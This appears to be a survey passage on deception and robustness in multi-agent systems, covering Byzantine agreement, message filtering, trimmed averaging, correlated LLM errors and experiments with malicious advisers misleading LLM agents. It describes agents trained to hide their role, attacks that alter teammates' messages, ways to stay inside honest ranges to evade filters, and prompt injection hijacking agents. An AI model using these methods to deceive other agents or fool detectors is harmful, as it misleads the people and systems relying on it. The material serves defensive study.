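Agents can also learn to mislead others if training rewards them for it. Aitchison and colleagues built a six-player game in which four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Blue players do not know the other players' teams, so the red player benefits from hiding its role.

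For each action, a deceptive red player estimates how an observer's belief about its role would change. Let ρ be the probability that a red player would take the action, divided by the average probability that a player in its position would take it, with each role weighted by how likely the observer thinks it is. The red player receives a bonus proportional to −log ρ, which is positive for actions that make it look less red.

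Suppose a blue player knows that the other five players are one red, one green and three blue. A red player would fire a certain shot 50% of the time, and any other player would fire it 5% of the time. The average across the five players is 14%, so ρ is about 3.6 (50% / 14%). When the shot is fired, the blue player's belief that the shooter is red rises from 20% to 71%, and the bonus is negative.

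Now suppose the red player walks beside the blue team, which a blue player would do 50% of the time and a red or green player 5% of the time. The average probability is 32%, so ρ is about 0.16. The blue player's suspicion falls to 3%, and the bonus is positive.

The calculation also depends on what the red player thinks the blue player can see. If the blue player does not know the general is nearby, a shot towards the general may reveal little. Aitchison and colleagues found that training with this bonus made red players better at misleading others and improved their results in the game. A detector based on how suspicious each action looks is therefore vulnerable to an opponent that can do the same calculation.

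### Filtering learned messages

Mostly between 2021 and 2023, other researchers studied teams of agents that share a goal and learn to communicate. These agents were small neural networks trained for a single game, unlike the general-purpose language models behind many of today's agents. Their messages were usually lists of numbers whose meaning developed during training, so nobody could read a message and judge whether it was plausible.

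Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained an attacker that controlled one team member's messages. The attacker learned to alter each message to reduce the team's reward as much as possible, with a penalty for changing the message too much. The hijacked agent kept acting normally, which made it harder to identify.

The defence by Xue and colleagues is a two-stage filter. A detector estimates the probability that an attacker has altered each message. A second network, the reconstructor, then tries to restore suspect messages to their original form. They trained the filter with labels showing which messages the attacker had altered, and with the original contents of those messages. They also trained the reconstructor to leave unaltered messages as they were, so that a false alarm would do less harm.

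In one task, three predators had to cooperate to catch prey on a grid. The attack reduced their reward by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. With the filter, the reward returned almost to its original level. In another task, cars had to cross junctions without colliding, and their success rates were:

| Task | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | 99.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
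| Four junctions | 94.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

The improvement at a single junction is convincing, but the improvement at four junctions could be due to chance, because those results varied by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. The filter also helped in battles in the video game *StarCraft II*, where teams under attack recovered to win about 60% of the time in one scenario and 55% in another. The filter worked poorly when Xue and colleagues disabled either of its stages.

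These tests used an attacker that did not adapt to the filter. When Xue and colleagues kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker against it, the predators' reward fell again, by about 30% in the first version and 20% in the second. They then trained several attackers and filters in turn, each against a mixture of the opponents produced so far. The resulting defence mixes several filters, so an attacker cannot tailor its messages to just one. In the predator and *StarCraft* tasks, the mixture improved the team's expected reward by 2% to 11% over a single filter.

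### Comparing what an agent says with what it does

A filter trained on old messages can also fail when honest agents change how they communicate. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) avoids this by checking whether a teammate's actions fit its messages. Each agent reports what it observes, and the receiver predicts what it would do in the sender's place and compares that with what the sender does.

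Suppose two robots are trying to cover as much of a map as possible. One tells the other that it has five unexplored squares to its east and one to its west, then goes west. The receiver would have gone east, so it rates the sender's choice as four squares worse than the one it would have made. If the receiver tolerates a difference of two, it counts the action as inconsistent with the report. The receiver starts by trusting every teammate fully, then adjusts its trust as consistent and inconsistent actions accumulate.

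Piazza and Behzadan tested their check on actions with three cooperative agents and one selfish agent that had learned to send misleading messages. At first, it performed about as well as a filter trained to recognise normal messages. The researchers then trained the cooperative agents further, so that they adapted their messages to the selfish agent's presence. After this training, the filter stopped working, but the check on actions did as well as before.

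The check wrongly distrusted honest agents more often than it wrongly trusted the selfish one. This may be partly because each cooperative agent had two honest teammates to judge and only one selfish one. Piazza and Behzadan also acknowledge that their design tended towards distrust.

The method requires the receiver to see the sender's actions and know how an honest agent would choose. This is reasonable for identical robots on a shared map, but a purchasing agent cannot see most of what a seller does and does not know the seller's decision rules. An honest seller with a different goal might also look inconsistent. A liar can pass the check by acting as though its lie were true, and it loses little by doing so when the best action is the same whether or not the lie is true.

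Defences based on theory of mind work only as well as the receiver's model of other agents. Alon and colleagues cite research showing that deceivers do well against agents that always play the same way, learn in biased ways, or act irrationally. Modelling many agents in detail can also take too much computation, so Piazza and Behzadan compare actions instead of modelling each teammate's beliefs.

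### Giving doubtful messages less weight

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) objects that reconstructing a message is often impractical, because a useful message contains something the receiver does not know and an attacker may have replaced all of it. The paper proposes "active defence", in which the receiver uses its own observations and memory to estimate how reliable each message is. For example, a robot that has already searched a location and found nothing has reason to doubt a message that the target is there.

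The receiver first gives each possible action a score based on its own observations. Each message then raises or lowers these scores by an amount multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to its total score.

Suppose a robot's own observations give a score of 1 to searching north and 0 to searching south, and a false message adds 3 to south. If the robot gives the message full weight, it goes south with a probability of 88%. With a reliability weight of 0.1, the message adds only 0.3, and the probability falls to 33%. The message still has some influence, which is useful if the robot was wrong to doubt it.

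Yu and colleagues trained the reliability estimator on genuine, random and deliberately misleading messages. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without any attack. This label measures whether a message is helpful rather than whether it is true, so a false message can be labelled reliable and an honest one unreliable.

Tests of the method used three tasks, each with five agents. In the first, agents told each other where to find food. In the second, they searched for a fixed target, and in the third, each agent knew the location of a treasure that only others could collect. The four attacks ranged from adding random noise to calculating the change that would most reduce the chance of an agent choosing the best action. None had appeared in the training data in the same form.

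Teams using active defence finished fastest overall. Training the agents under attack also helped, but made them slightly slower when there was no attack. A method that followed the consensus of all messages did badly without attacks, because it ignored information that only one agent had. Active defence worked even better when the estimator was replaced with a hypothetical one that never made mistakes, so errors in judging messages were still slowing the teams down.

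Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less robust when messages are likely to contain information that only the sender has. The receiver then has little to compare those messages with.

### False objects in shared sensor data

Cars that share sensor data could face the same problem with more at stake. One car might warn another about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A hijacked car could falsely report a pedestrian to make others brake, or fail to report a real one.

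Suppose 2% of the pedestrian reports a car receives are false. The car's own sensors miss a visible pedestrian in 5% of scans and detect one that does not exist in 1%. If the car has a clear view of the reported spot and one scan finds nobody, the pedestrian is still 71% likely to be real, because false reports are rare. After three empty scans, the probability falls to 0.6% if the errors are independent. Glare that hides a pedestrian from one scan may also affect the next, so the car should be less certain that the report is false.

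The car also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, it should brake whenever the probability of a real pedestrian exceeds about 0.1%. Even three empty scans would not justify ignoring the report. An attacker can therefore make the car brake without convincing it that the pedestrian exists. Slowing gently while scanning again would make the attack less disruptive and still leave time to stop.

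The car's sensors cannot see behind the van, so they would find nobody there whether or not the pedestrian existed. An empty scan therefore leaves the probability at 98%. The car should slow down, but it would do the same for a false report. Rejecting every report that the car's own sensors cannot confirm would stop the attack, but it would also remove much of the benefit of sharing data, which is most useful for detecting hidden pedestrians.

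A third car that can see behind the van could help check the report. The receiving car could also check whether the sender brakes for the pedestrian it reports. That second check may catch a careless liar, but not an honest car whose sensors have been deceived. Xue and colleagues mention an experiment in which a few small stickers on the road tricked self-driving cars into entering the opposite lane. A car that mistakes something on the road for an obstacle would report the obstacle and swerve to avoid it, so its behaviour would match its report.

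### Lies that fit everything the receiver can observe

Behaviour is evidence of deception only if honest and deceptive agents are likely to behave differently. If a deceiver's messages and actions look the same to the receiver as an honest agent's, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver cannot use them to tell whether the agent is deceptive. More computing power or a deeper model of the deceiver would not change this.

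Alon and colleagues point out that a deceiver gains nothing unless it eventually departs from the behaviour it is imitating. In a long series of small exchanges, a purchasing agent may notice this departure while most of its money is still safe. But if the seller waits for one large order to cheat, the agent will detect the anomaly only after losing the money.

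## Group decision rules that tolerate false reports

A purchasing agent that cannot tell which of its advisers is lying can still limit the damage by combining their reports, most simply by majority vote. If five advisers vote on whether a seller is reliable and one of them lies, the lie changes the result only when the other four are evenly split. The purchasing agent still needs a limit on the number of liars.

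Voting is harder when several agents must act on the same result. A Byzantine agent, which may behave arbitrarily, can tell one agent "yes" and another "no", so that honest agents count different votes and reach different decisions.

### Three agents and one liar

Suppose three manufacturers' agents pool their toner orders for a bulk discount, which they get only if they all order on the same day. One agent, the coordinator, tells the other two, P and Q, either "order" or "wait". The honest agents should all do the same thing, and if the coordinator is honest, they should do what it says.

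In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described generals around a besieged city who must agree whether to attack. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others. All the honest recipients must follow the same order, and if the commander is honest, they must follow the order he sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that with three generals, one of whom may be a liar, no procedure can guarantee both conditions if messages are unsigned.

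Suppose P hears "order" from the coordinator, but Q tells P that the coordinator said "wait". There are two possible explanations:

- Q is lying. The coordinator is honest, so P must order.
- The coordinator is lying, and really did tell Q to wait.

P receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to order in both. By the same reasoning, Q has to obey the "wait" it heard directly. In the second case, P and Q are both honest, but P orders and Q waits. Sending more messages does not help, because the liar can keep repeating its story.

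In general, N agents can cope with B liars only if N is at least 3B + 1. The proof relies on the result that three agents cannot cope with one liar. If six agents could cope with two liars, three agents could each simulate two of the six and so cope with one liar. Lamport and colleagues also showed that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, needs just as many agents.

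Four agents are enough to tolerate one liar among them. The coordinator sends an instruction to P, Q and R, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of the three messages it has received. If the coordinator says "order" but R tells the others it heard "wait", P and Q each have two messages saying "order" and one saying "wait", so both order. If the coordinator is the liar and tells P and Q to order but R to wait, all three agents have two messages saying "order" and one saying "wait", so all three order.

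To tolerate more liars, agents must relay what others relayed to them, and the number of messages grows quickly. One instruction takes nine messages among four agents with one liar, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three. The procedure also assumes that messages arrive and that receivers know who sent each one and notice when one is missing.

### What signatures change

Signatures remove the ambiguity in the three-agent case. If Q shows P a "wait" signed by the coordinator, P knows that Q did not invent it. P and Q then both hold two contradictory instructions signed by the coordinator, so they know that the coordinator is lying. Both can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "if in doubt, wait". Lamport and colleagues proved that, with signatures, honest agents can agree on what a coordinator said no matter how many of the other agents are liars.

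Agreeing on how everyone voted does not protect a vote against a majority of liars. Three honest agents in a group of ten can agree on exactly how all ten voted, but the seven liars will still win. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change a majority decision only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. That argument is reasonable for a choice between two good plans, but less so for a question of fact, such as whether a seller's warehouse exists, where honest agents may be divided because half of them are mistaken.

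Agreement also does not guarantee that the agreed information is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same ones. If the seller's stock list is forged, the three manufacturers' agents can all agree on an order for toner that does not exist.

### Trimming extreme reports

When reports are numbers, an agent can discard the most extreme ones. Suppose six agents report the market price of a toner cartridge as $0, $20, $21, $22, $24 and $50. The $0 is a lie, and the $50 is an honest mistake by an agent that looked up the wrong model. The purchasing agent knows neither of these things, but assumes that at most one of the six is lying. It drops the lowest and highest reports and averages the rest:

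(20 + 21 + 22 + 24) / 4 = $21.75

The ordinary average is $22.83, which is also reasonable, but only because the lie and the mistake happen to pull in opposite directions. If the liar had reported $5,000, the results would be quite different:

| Liar's report | Ordinary average | Trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $22.83 | $21.75 | $21.50 |
| $5,000 | $856.17 | $29.25 | $23.00 |

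The trimmed average is within the range of the honest reports. If the liar's report is one of the two dropped, only honest reports remain. Otherwise, both dropped reports are honest, and the liar's report falls between them. To cope with B liars, the agent has to drop B reports from each end.

The liar can still influence the result within that range. In this example, reporting $50 raises the trimmed average to $29.25, as much as reporting $5,000 does, and looks far less suspicious.

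A Byzantine liar could also send $0 to one agent and $5,000 to another, leaving them with estimates of $21.75 and $29.25. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Dolev, Lynch and colleagues solved this problem by repeating the procedure. In each round, every agent sends its latest estimate to all the others, then trims and averages what it receives. With six agents and one liar, the gap between the highest and lowest honest estimates falls to at most a quarter of its previous size each round. The honest reports here start $30 apart, so the honest agents' estimates are within a cent of each other after six rounds.

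The method again needs at least 3B + 1 agents. It also assumes a time limit on messages, because without one an agent cannot tell a slow partner from one that has stopped working. Dolev and colleagues gave a version that works without a time limit but needs more than five agents for every liar.

### Agents that hear only some of the others

Trimming can fail when agents do not all hear each other, even if none of them lies. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group. To guard against two liars, each agent ignores up to two reports above its own estimate and up to two below.

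If everyone in the first group starts at $20 and everyone in the second at $30, each agent in the first group hears two reports of $30 and discards them as extreme. The second group does the same with the reports of $20, so neither group ever changes its estimate. No agent hears from enough members of the other group for any of their reports to survive trimming, even though the network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five agents to split it in two.

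The network therefore needs what LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. Suppose up to F agents may lie, each telling everyone the same thing. The honest agents are certain to converge if and only if every pair of non-overlapping groups meets at least one of two conditions. Either every member of one group hears from at least F + 1 agents outside that group, or at least F + 1 agents across the two groups each hear from at least F + 1 agents outside their own group. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) proved a similar condition for liars that tell different agents different things.

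Agents can avoid this requirement by relaying signed messages. In *An Analysis of Multi-hop Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Local Communication* (2021), agents pass on each other's signed estimates until every honest agent has heard from every other, then trim and average. This only requires a path of honest agents between any two honest agents, but each update takes several rounds of messages.

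### Deciding from many small sets of messages

An agent cannot sort messages from lowest to highest if they describe what other agents see. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, proposed comparing the decisions that the messages lead to. Their method, the ablated message ensemble, was designed for small neural networks that learn to play cooperative games. It works like this:

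1. During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages, where k is a small number.
2. In use, it takes every possible set of k messages it has received and works out what it would do if it had only that set.
3. It takes the most common action. If the action is a number, such as a speed, it takes the median.

Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them false, and k is 2. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 contain no false message. Because these pairs are the majority, the median must lie within the range of actions based on them, whatever the false messages contain. With sets of three, only 20 of the 56 would contain no false message, so the guarantee would fail. With single messages, the agent could tolerate three false ones out of eight.

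If the agent is choosing between separate actions, the winning action needs more than 13 of the 28 votes to guarantee that at least one honest pair supports it. This guarantee is fairly weak because that pair may be the one with the least useful information.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents collecting food and on ten distributors restocking three products for 300 buyers. They trained attackers to find the most harmful false messages for one victim. Without a defence, the victim sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. With the ensemble, one or two false messages made little difference. The guarantee does not cover three false messages, but the victim still did better than undefended agents in that case.

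Larger sets gave the agent more information when nobody was lying, but made the agent easier to mislead. The method also relies on honest messages overlapping enough to lead to similar decisions. If only one agent has seen a danger, most sets will leave out its warning. Agents that run on language models would also need more computation, because they would have to make 28 decisions instead of one. The agent can use a random sample of the sets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

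### Tests on language-model agents

Classical agreement methods assume that honest agents follow the procedure exactly, but a language model instructed to reach agreement may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent sent the others a number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

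The agents often failed even when all of them were honest, succeeding in 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16, 33.3%.

Some of these honest groups were warned that malicious agents might be present. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and unwarned groups reached agreement in about half the time. None of the groups contained malicious agents, so the drop of 16 percentage points was due entirely to distrust.

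Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of malicious agents. They report that the success rate collapsed with even one malicious agent. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on a wrong or inconsistent result.

The voting rule probably made obstruction easier. Stopping required votes from two-thirds of the 12 agents, or eight. With four malicious agents, only eight were honest, so a single hesitant honest agent could keep the group from stopping. The malicious agents also had instructions to prevent agreement, and running out of time counted as a win for them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about liars that want the group to choose a particular number.

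Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether trimming would help. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and again asked them to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Ordinary software removed the B highest and B lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them, where B was the number of malicious agents. The table shows how many of ten trials ended in agreement at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is:

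| Temperature | Two malicious, no trimming | Two malicious, trimming | Four malicious, no trimming | Four malicious, trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

At a temperature of 0.5, trimming raised the share of trials that ended in agreement from 10% to 100%, but the 10% is partly bad luck. In other batches of ten trials with two malicious agents and no trimming, between 20% and 70% ended in agreement. The improvement with trimming is still too consistent to be chance.

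Trimming the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from 60% to 100% even when there were no malicious agents. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving each agent a short list of similar numbers, which makes it easier to settle on one.

The malicious agents were also easy to filter out because some were told to push towards the top of the range and others towards the bottom, and none knew about the trimming. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter. The task also had no correct answer, so a group of programs that always chose 25 would have had a perfect score. A purchasing agent looking up the real price of toner needs an answer that is correct as well as agreed on.

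### Scoring answers on the receiver's side

Questions with correct answers raise a different difficulty, because an agent cannot trim a list of mathematical arguments by size. One option is to rank answers by how confident their senders say they are, but a liar can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have each receiver do the scoring instead. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, every agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps:

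1. It exchanges answers with its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer itself, ignoring any confidence the neighbour claims.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F.
4. It revises its own answer in light of those that remain, or keeps it if none is better.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a method that relies on claimed confidence, using groups of seven agents and six rounds. In the first three tests below, four strong agents worked with two weaker ones and one adversary. The last had four strong agents and three adversaries. The adversaries gave answers from a weak model and claimed complete confidence. The table shows how often the strong agents were right when every agent could hear every other:

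| Mathematics test | Strong model | Before discussion | After, using claimed confidence | After, using receivers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks MATH sample | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Receivers' scores prevented most of the damage, but the strong agents would have done better in three of the four tests by ignoring all the other agents. The weaker agents benefited most clearly, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. With this method, seven agents need 91 calls to a language model over six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once and they vote.

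Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, which did not try to write persuasive wrong answers. A prompt injection in an answer might also raise that answer's score.

### Votes with shared errors

A majority can be more accurate than any of its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a seller is honest, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

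0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

If 15 agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. But if the agents are identical copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

A liar also removes much of the benefit. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, a correct majority requires at least three of the other four to be right, and its probability falls to 65%. The purchasing agent would do better to ask any one honest agent, if it knew which were honest.

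Most groups fall between full independence and perfect copying. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time. Half the time, all the agents rely on the same source and give the same answer, and otherwise their errors are independent. A majority vote of five agents is then right about 77% of the time. Even with a million agents, it would be right only 85% of the time, because adding agents doesn't help when they all use the same source.

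*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general formula. Let p be each agent's probability of being right, N the number of agents, and ρ the average correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is. The variance of the share of agents that are right is

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the variance that N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents would have. If ρ is 0.5, as in the example above, 15 agents are equivalent by this measure to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that figure above two.

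Language models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model chose the right answer. A user might not know in advance which model will be best, but a vote among 15 models of similar quality with independent errors would have been far more accurate.

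Using better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, models agreed in their errors even though they answered separately. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes full independence as unattainable because models learn from overlapping data. Discussion can make the problem worse if agents conform to their peers.

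Shared weaknesses can also push the number of liars past the limit. A group of ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine ones, but if all ten run the same model and read the same poisoned invoice, one prompt injection could hijack them all. A Sybil attack could also exceed the limit. Before counting votes, the purchasing agent should therefore find out who runs the voters, which models they use and where they got their information. For example, five reviewers that all read the seller's website provide little more evidence than one.

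## How language-model agents respond to misleading advice

Language models often discount advice from a biased source when a question states the source's motive, but they do so much less reliably when they receive the advice during a task. In 2026 experiments, an adviser that concealed its aims talked shopping agents out of the best deal and coding agents out of the only safe fix, although the same models rated the adviser's suggestions as bad when researchers asked about them.

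### Judging a speaker's motives

Oktar and colleagues tested their rational model of vigilance on people, who read about strangers, friends and partners earning different bonuses for their recommendations. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues put similar scenarios to ten language models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model rated the recommended product for all 16 combinations of four speakers and four bonuses. In separate conversations, it rated how far it trusted each speaker and how good each bonus was for the speaker.

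Wu and colleagues then calculated what a rational listener with the same views of the speakers and bonuses would conclude. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's product ratings rose and fell exactly in line with that listener's.

| Models | Correlation with the rational listener | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
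| o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| Three small models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

The reasoning models in the second row, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the large non-reasoning models. In another experiment, models estimated a number and then saw another player's figure, either as deliberate advice or as an answer they had "spied" on. Like people, they gave the spied answer more weight than the advice. But when they wrote out their reasoning first, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's figure, whereas people moved about a third of the way.

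The correlations nearly disappeared when Wu and colleagues used real advertising. They removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos and asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. Correlations with the rational listener ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The fit was generally better for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that extra detail distracted the models from the speaker's motives.

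These low correlations do not show that the models believed the advertisements. Wu and colleagues had no independent measure of product quality, so they could test only whether a model's ratings were consistent with each other. A model might reasonably consider the advertisement's claims about the product, which the rational listener ignores. All the channels were also paid, so their incentives probably varied less than bonuses of $0 to $1,000, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

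### Advice during a task

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used tasks with right answers. They tested six frontier models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI, in three settings:

- In four web navigation tasks, the agent followed links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game while avoiding viruses.
- In ten shopping tasks, it chose the best of four real listings for an item and had to avoid a scam.
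- In ten coding tasks, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one fixed a security flaw, and the others left it in place or added new flaws.

Before each decision, a separate model, GPT-5, sent the agent a suggestion. The agent was told that the suggestion came from an external adviser but was not told the adviser's goal. The adviser had the right answer and instructions either to argue for it or to steer the agent away from it. In one shopping task, a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro cost about half as much as some of the other options. The malicious adviser presented the price as a bargain, while the helpful one gave it as a reason for caution.

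The table shows how often the six models succeeded on average:

| Setting | No advice | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Coding | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice reduced the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. In the shopping tasks, agents did slightly worse than the 25% success rate of picking a listing at random. Based on these averages, an agent gains from reading advice only if more than about two-thirds of its advisers are helpful.

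The results for individual models are less certain because there were few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to zero in web navigation, but that setting had only four tasks, so each accounts for 25 percentage points. The overall drop is more convincing because success fell in all 18 combinations of model and setting. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice, although 18 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate link.

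Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice averaged 0.54, and every model rated the helpful advice higher. But in web navigation, the models rated even helpful advice at only 0.05 on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated malicious advice at only −0.17.

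### The vigilance harness

If an agent can recognise bad advice but follows it anyway, ordinary software can make it use its own judgement. Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness" that questions the model in three separate conversations, so that the adviser's arguments cannot influence all of its answers:

1. The model reads the advice and identifies the recommended action.
2. Without seeing the advice, the model rates the result of that action. This rating, v, is between −1 and 1.
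3. Without seeing the advice or the rating, the model chooses an action of its own.
4. The harness uses the rating to update λ, the weight it gives the adviser, which starts at 0.5.
5. If the two actions differ, the harness takes the adviser's when λ is greater than τ, a fixed weight for the agent's own ability. Otherwise it takes the agent's.

The harness treats λ as the probability that the adviser is helpful. It assumes that a rating of v has a likelihood of (1 + v)/2 if the adviser is helpful and (1 − v)/2 if it is malicious. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

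q = (1 + v)λ / ((1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ))

The harness moves only part of the way from λ to q. With a step size α, the update is

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (q − λ)

Suppose τ is 0.7, α is 0.5, and λ starts at 0.5. If the model rates the first recommendation at 0.8, q is 0.9 and λ rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.66. This is below τ, so the agent still makes its own choice. A second recommendation rated at 0.8 raises λ to about 0.77, and the agent starts to follow the adviser. If the model rates the next one at −0.8, λ falls to about 0.58 and the agent returns to its own choices.

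Robinson and colleagues set τ to each model's estimated success rate without advice. They compared the harness with a simple warning that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the advice was right. Against malicious advisers, the harness raised success by 36.4 points and the warning by 18.1. With helpful advisers, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6.

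| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives no advice | 71% | 71% |
| Advice, no defence | 31% | 91% |
| Advice with a warning | 49% | 76% |
| Advice with the harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness kept only about 3 of the 20 points that helpful advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues describe it as largely keeping that benefit. If half of all advisers are helpful, agents with the harness succeed about 70% of the time, no better than they would without advice. The harness also takes three queries to reach that result.

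Much of this comes from the choice of τ. In the shopping and coding tasks the agent makes only one decision, so the harness updates λ only once. λ starts at 0.5, and a positive rating v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4, which is at most 0.75. An agent with τ = 0.7 therefore follows the adviser only if it rates the action above about 0.89, and an agent with τ = 0.8 never does.

With τ = 0.5, the harness follows a single recommendation whenever the model rates it above zero. Robinson and colleagues tried this setting too, and it did much better in the shopping and coding tasks:

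| Shopping and coding tasks | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives no advice | 67% | 67% |
| Advice, no defence | 31% | 95% |
| Harness, τ set to estimated ability | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |

At τ = 0.5, the harness did at least as well as no defence with every kind of adviser, and better than ignoring all advice as long as more than about a quarter of advisers are helpful. At τ = 0.2, agents failed every shopping and coding task against malicious advisers. One bad rating cannot reduce λ below 0.25, so the harness always followed the advice.

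The same setting of 0.5 worked badly in web navigation, where success with a helpful adviser fell to 33%. The harness relies on the models' ratings, so this may be because the models rated even good links close to zero. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the models rated bad moves too generously, and the simple warning worked better than the harness.

Success rates also count every failure equally, although downloading a virus is much worse than missing a bargain. When an error would be that harmful, the agent has good reason to set τ high, even though it will then ignore some helpful advice.

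The separate conversations do not prevent all manipulation. The model that rates a listing does not see the adviser's message, but it still reads the listing, which a scammer may have written. A prompt injection in that text could raise the listing's rating.

### Learning whom to believe

An agent that cannot tell whether an answer is correct may still be able to judge how reliable its source is. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the track records of other agents, or peers. In the first tests, a small model answered mathematics or programming questions with help from two peers. One had answered all five previous questions correctly, and the other had got all five wrong. The researchers trained the model by rewarding it for correct answers, and throughout training the peer with the good record was also right about the current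 question.

They then changed the peers' behaviour in two ways. In one test the peers swapped roles, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and the other was right. In another, both were wrong. The results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5-3B, on mathematics questions were:

| Current question | Peers gave only answers | Peers also gave reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Peer with the good record is right | 73.0% | 86.5% |
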